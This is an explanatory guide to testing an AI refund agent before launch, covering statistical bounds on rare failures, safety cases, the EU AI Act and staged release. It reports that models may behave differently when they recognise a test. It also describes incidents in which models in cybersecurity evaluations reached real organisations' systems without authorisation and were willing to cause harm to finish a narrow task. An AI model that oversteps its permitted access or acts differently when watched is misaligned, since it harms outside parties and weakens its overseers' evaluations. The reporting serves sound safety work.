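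| Heavy load | Ten times the usual number of requests for an hour | The limit on total payments works and no request disappears |
| Response | A wrong test payment at an hour that staff don't know in advance | Staff stop payments within 30 minutes |

The 70% requirement prevents an agent from passing by referring everything. The Sunday-night drill in the previous section took 43 minutes, so it would fail the response test.

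Before testing starts, the owner should write down the rule that the agent goes live only if it passes every test. NIST suggests separate testing teams, so someone other than the developer should apply the rule. If the agent fails, the shop repairs it and repeats the tests with new ordinary requests, because a developer can easily tune an agent to the old ones without meaning to.

Repeated attempts also make a lucky pass more likely. An agent that pays the wrong person in 1% of cases has about a 5% chance of handling 300 requests without an error. If the shop runs this test ten times and none of its repairs helps, the agent has about a 40% chance of passing at least once. The shop should keep a record of failed attempts and require more trials after several failures.

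The shop can also use the record of conditions to decide when payments should be paused after launch. If the agent failed safely when 20% of database calls failed but paid somebody twice at 50%, it should not go live until the shop has fixed it or added ordinary code that pauses payments well before the failure rate reaches 50%. The shop would also have to test that pause.

### What a run of clean trials proves

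Suppose the agent makes a wrong payment with probability $p$ on each request, independently of the others. The chance of no wrong payments in $n$ requests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves plausible at the 95% confidence level:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table shows what it means for a shop with 1,000 requests a week.

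| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Time to receive that many requests |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | About 2 days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 3 weeks |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 30 weeks |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or one in 100,000 | Nearly 6 years |

A 95% confidence level means that an agent with a failure rate above 1% would pass a test of 300 requests less than 5% of the time. The probability that an agent that passed has a failure rate of 1% or less also depends on how common such rates are among similar agents, so it may not be 95%.

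Published safety tests are often too small to reveal much about rare failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examines sets of prompts that try to provoke harmful output. If a model produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts, a set of 313 prompts will reveal none 73.1% of the time. The largest set in the paper has 2,100 prompts, so even a perfect result supports only an upper bound of 0.14% on the rate of harmful output.

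A rule that allows no errors will reject many good agents. An agent with a true error rate of 0.3%, well below the 1% limit, would pass 300 trials only 41% of the time. The shop could instead run 773 trials and allow up to three errors. This supports the same 1% bound, and the same agent would pass about 80% of the time. The shop has to choose between these rules before it sees any results.

Many current agents would probably fail either version. In Princeton's tests, GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 6.4% of its runs on airline tasks. An agent that erred at that rate on payments would make about 19 wrong payments in 300 requests. To pass, it would have to recognise and refer most of its doubtful cases.

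### Why repeated runs of a few tasks are not enough

Testing 300 different requests once each is more likely to reveal a rare but consistent failure than testing 30 requests ten times each. Suppose an agent always pays the wrong person when a gift has two buyers, and such gifts make up 1% of requests. A random sample of 30 requests has a 74% chance of containing none of them, so a tester could run each request ten times and report 300 clean trials without finding the failure. With a random sample of 300 different requests, the chance of missing them all is only 5%.

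Statisticians describe this with an effective number of trials. For $n$ runs in total, with $m$ runs of each task and a correlation $\rho$ between the results of runs on the same task, it is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

If every run of a task ends the same way, the correlation $\rho$ is 1, so the 300 runs count as only 30 independent trials and the bound is about 10% instead of 1%. With a correlation of 0.5, they count as about 55 trials and the bound is about 5.5%. The shop can't estimate the correlation from a test without failures, so it should assume a correlation of 1 and use the number of tasks as the number of trials.

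Developers' reports often make this hard to judge. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined AI companies' published results of zero or near zero. An OpenAI result came from repeated runs of one task, while an Anthropic result counted tasks that the model attempted 30 times each. Neither count can be treated as a number of independent trials. A 0% reported without a denominator is even weaker evidence, since it could be 0.4% rounded down.

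Repetition is still useful for finding failures that occur only on some runs. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) ran a fixed set of prompts many times on a small Gemma model. About 5.5% of responses were failures even at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to minimise random variation. If a request fails 5.5% of the time, testing it three times will miss the failure 84% of the time. The shop should therefore use most of its test runs on different requests and repeat the few that could do the most damage.

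### Reaching rare failures with fewer tests

A small shop can't wait six years to receive 300,000 requests. Several methods can reveal more about rare failures from fewer tests, but each relies on an extra assumption.

#### Searching for failures

A tester can search for requests that make the agent fail rather than wait for them to turn up. Pan and colleagues describe one way to do this, a reliability engineering method called accelerated testing. Engineers run more tasks than normal use would produce, make the inputs harder, or make the agent's environment worse, for example by breaking tools. An afternoon of this testing might expose a defect that random requests would take years to trigger.

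A failure found this way proves that the defect exists but doesn't show how often customers will encounter it. Finding no failures is reassuring only if the testers are at least as inventive as the shop's customers and thieves, and they probably aren't if they spend only a week testing.

#### Oversampling and reweighting

If the shop knows which requests are risky, it can test many more of them than it normally receives and then correct for their true frequency. The overall error rate is

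$$p=\sum_k w_k\,p_k$$

where $w_k$ is the share of real requests in category $k$ and $p_k$ is the error rate in that category. Suppose gifts paid for with foreign cards make up 1% of requests. The shop tests 300 of them, along with 300 others, and finds 30 errors among the gifts. The gifts have an error rate of 10%, so they contribute 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.1%, to the overall rate. A random sample of 600 requests would have missed this problem 55% of the time.

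The method depends on the shop choosing the right category and knowing its share of requests. If requests for such gifts rise to 5% of the total before Christmas, their contribution to the overall failure rate rises to 0.5%. Oversampling also doesn't improve the estimate for the other 99% of requests. If none of the 300 tests on those requests fails, their failure rate could still be as high as 1%.

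#### Extrapolation

A tester can also use common, mild failures to estimate the rate of rare, severe ones. Suppose a large retailer has no payment limit and finds that one request in 1,000 loses more than $100. If losses follow the heavy-tailed model from the earlier discussion of severity, with an exponent of 1.2, about one request in 250,000 will lose more than $10,000. With an exponent of 0.8, the figure is one in 40,000. A sample of 20 wrong payments is too small to distinguish reliably between the two exponents.

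Extrapolation also assumes that small and large failures have the same cause. An agent that occasionally confuses two customers may send a $20 refund or a $2,000 refund to the wrong person through the same error. But an agent that refunds a whole day's orders has a different defect, and counting misdirected refunds would not show how often that happens.

#### Testing the safeguards separately

A wrong payment above $50 requires two failures: the agent has to request it, and the payment limit has to let it through. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes a 2020 result that combines clean tests of separate components without assuming that they fail independently. With 95% confidence, the chance of a system failure is at most

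$$\frac{\ln 20}{N_{\min}}\approx\frac{3}{N_{\min}}$$

To find $N_{\min}$, the tester lists every minimal set of components that can bring down the system by failing together, adds up the tests of the components in each set, and takes the lowest total. Here the only such set is the agent and the payment limit. The limit is a few lines of ordinary code, so a computer can check it 299,700 times in minutes. With 300 tests of the agent, the total is 300,000, which supports a bound of one in 100,000.

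This method works only if the tests of each component resemble what it will handle in use. If every test amount is in dollars, the shop won't learn that the code ignores the currency and lets through a refund of 50 euros even when that is worth more than $50. The bound would also be meaningless if there were another route to the payment service. Even so, this is the most promising method for the shop, because the shop can inspect simple code far more thoroughly than it can inspect a language model.

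### Safety cases and residual risk

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. It divides a main claim into smaller ones, each with its own evidence and assumptions. The United Kingdom began to require safety cases for offshore oil and gas platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

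The main claim about the refund agent could be that wrong payments will cost the shop at most $500 a week on average and never more than $50 each.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1% of requests lead to a wrong payment | 300 clean trials on different requests | New requests resemble those of the past year |
| No payment exceeds $50 | Tests and inspection of the payment limit | Every payment passes through the limit |
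| Tool faults don't cause double payments | Fault-injection tests | Real faults resemble the injected ones |
| Staff can stop payments within 30 minutes | An unannounced drill at night | Somebody is also on call during holidays |

The shop can then compare the remaining risk with its threshold. With $N$ requests a week, $n$ clean trials and a maximum payment of $M$ dollars, the average weekly loss is at most about

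$$N\times\frac{3}{n}\times M=1{,}000\times\frac{3}{300}\times 50=500$$

The agent just meets the $500 threshold. Raising the payment limit to $200 would require 1,200 clean trials to meet the same threshold. If the agent could not pass that many, the owner could keep the lower limit and have staff handle larger refunds. Raising the threshold after seeing the results would be a mistake, because the test would no longer constrain the decision.

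A weakness of any safety case is that its author usually wants to release the system. Writing down the assumptions helps because a reviewer can then challenge each one. For example, a reviewer might point out that none of the past year's requests were about concert tickets.

An outside review can also change how readers understand a conclusion they accept. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports that make a similar kind of case for its own models. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the company's models in July were low, but thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own early-warning threshold by then. METR saw a private version of the report and other unpublished data. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, but METR was free to disclose that Anthropic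 had done so.

### The European Union's fail-safe requirement

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, providers may achieve robustness through technical redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans". The law leaves the choice of method open and sets no maximum failure rate. An explanatory passage in the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 75*, describes fail-safe plans as mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation when it detects certain anomalies or leaves predetermined boundaries.

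The requirement does not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas of use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system already on the market by the relevant date must comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company could therefore release a high-risk system just before the deadline and run it for years without meeting Article 15.

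The Act's high-risk areas include recruitment, credit scoring, education and critical infrastructure, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Refunds are not among them, so the shop's agent would probably not count as high-risk. If the shop used an agent to choose whom to hire, Article 15 would apply.

### What tests before launch can miss

Critics of pre-launch testing point out that nobody can test for conditions that nobody has imagined. Statisticians have a partial answer, which uses the failures that a test does find. If a trial of $n$ requests reveals $f_1$ kinds of failure exactly once each, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next request brings a new kind of failure is

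$$\frac{f_1}{n}$$

If a trial reveals many kinds of failure only once each, that suggests many others remain undiscovered. For example, if a trial of 1,000 requests reveals 12 kinds of failure, four of them only once, the shop should expect about 0.4% of later requests, or four a week, to fail in a way it has not seen.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an upper bound on the chance of an unseen failure that stays valid no matter when the tester stops. Its simulations repeatedly sampled 3,000 sessions from a collection of 4,961 whose failures were already classified, so the true chance was known, as it wouldn't be for a shop testing its own system. The bound applies only to requests from the same population as the test, so it doesn't cover requests about tickets that the shop starts selling next spring.

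A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, so Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists knowing how evaluations go wrong among the skills evaluators need.

A more routine problem is that updates can invalidate earlier results. Pan and colleagues propose that the written case for a system's reliability should list in advance the changes that require new evidence. As Toloka's tests showed, a newer model can do worse than the one it replaces. The shop might not know about some changes, since its payment company can alter a data field without telling anyone. The shop can limit these problems by staying on one model version where its supplier allows this, and by running the full set of automated tests every night.

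### Test environments must also fail safely

A test can cause the harm it was meant to prevent. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but that the models did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that ran the test environment.

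The earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic found them only in late July, after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted it to check its own records. Neither of the two affected organisations it could initially reach had noticed anything. Six of the 141,006 runs reviewed were involved in the incidents, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a trial of 300 runs would have had roughly a 1% chance of revealing the problem. The actual chance would be even lower, because four of the six runs came from the same scenario and were not independent.

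Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what people intend. A month later, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identified failures of both kinds. The models may have explained away signs that the systems were real, and they were willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic also acknowledged that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

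Test partners are now asked to verify that the test environment is isolated before every evaluation and to monitor each run in real time, so that software can stop a run that goes beyond its permitted scope. Instructions should state what the model must not do rather than make claims about the environment that may be false. Testers should also confirm that each task is solvable, because an agent that can't reach its intended target may look for another one.

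The refund shop needs similar precautions. Its test agent should use a payment account with no money in it, and the shop should confirm this before each session by attempting a one-cent payment. The shop should also block outgoing email, since an address invented for a test customer may belong to a real person. But these barriers make the test less realistic. For example, a practice payment service may always answer within a second, while the real one sometimes takes a minute.

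### Staged release and its limits

Tests can't reproduce everything, so an operator can introduce the real system gradually and limit the damage it can do at each stage. The shop might use four stages.

| Stage | What the agent may do | When the shop moves on |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Draft decisions on real requests while staff decide them independently | The first 300 drafts within the operating range contain no wrong payment |
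| Approval | Propose refunds that an employee has to approve | Two weeks pass without a serious error |
| Small share | Pay refunds of up to $20 on a tenth of requests | The first 300 payments show no error after eight weeks for complaints |
| Full range | Pay refunds of up to $50 on all requests within the range | Random audits and monitoring continue |

Engineers call the small-share stage a canary release, after the birds that miners carried to detect poisonous gas. RAND's *Misuse-Resilience Testing* refers readers to guides on canary releases for machine-learning models and to tools for chaos engineering. A canary release limits the losses from unexpected errors. If the agent unexpectedly pays the wrong person in 5% of cases, it will lose at most $100 a week on a tenth of 1,000 requests, but could lose $2,500 at full range.

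Staged release also helps with unforeseen conditions, because real customers send requests that no tester would think of. The EU AI Act lets providers test many high-risk systems in real conditions before putting them on the market, under a real-world testing plan.

Each stage can miss problems, though. In shadow mode, customers reply to what staff write rather than to the agent's drafts, so the shop never sees how a conversation with the agent would have continued. In the approval stage, an employee who has approved 100 correct refund proposals in a row may stop reading them. The shop can measure this by planting a few wrong proposals and counting how many the employee catches.

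Some failures appear only at full scale. During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's taxis needed help far faster than staff could provide it, and a trial with ten cars would not have produced that backlog. Thieves may also ignore an agent that handles only $20 refunds, then look for ways to exploit it when the limit rises. A small trial of that agent in March would also reveal little about how it would handle refund requests in the week after Christmas.

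Staged release is a poor choice when a single failure would be intolerable, because it exposes real people to a system that nobody has shown to be safe. A hospital could reasonably run a diagnostic system in shadow mode, where its output doesn't affect care, but it shouldn't let the system choose doses for a tenth of its patients as a test, because a wrong dose could be fatal. Even when a shop tests a system that handles refunds, the customers in the trial bear some of the risk, so the shop should promise to correct any mistake quickly at its own expense.

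The process would also take the shop about 15 weeks: about a week in shadow mode, two weeks of approvals, a month to collect 300 small payments and eight weeks to wait for complaints. If its supplier replaced the model twice a year and the shop started again each time, the agent would be in a restricted stage for more than half the year. The shop could shorten the process after minor changes, such as a new greeting, but a new model should go back to shadow mode.
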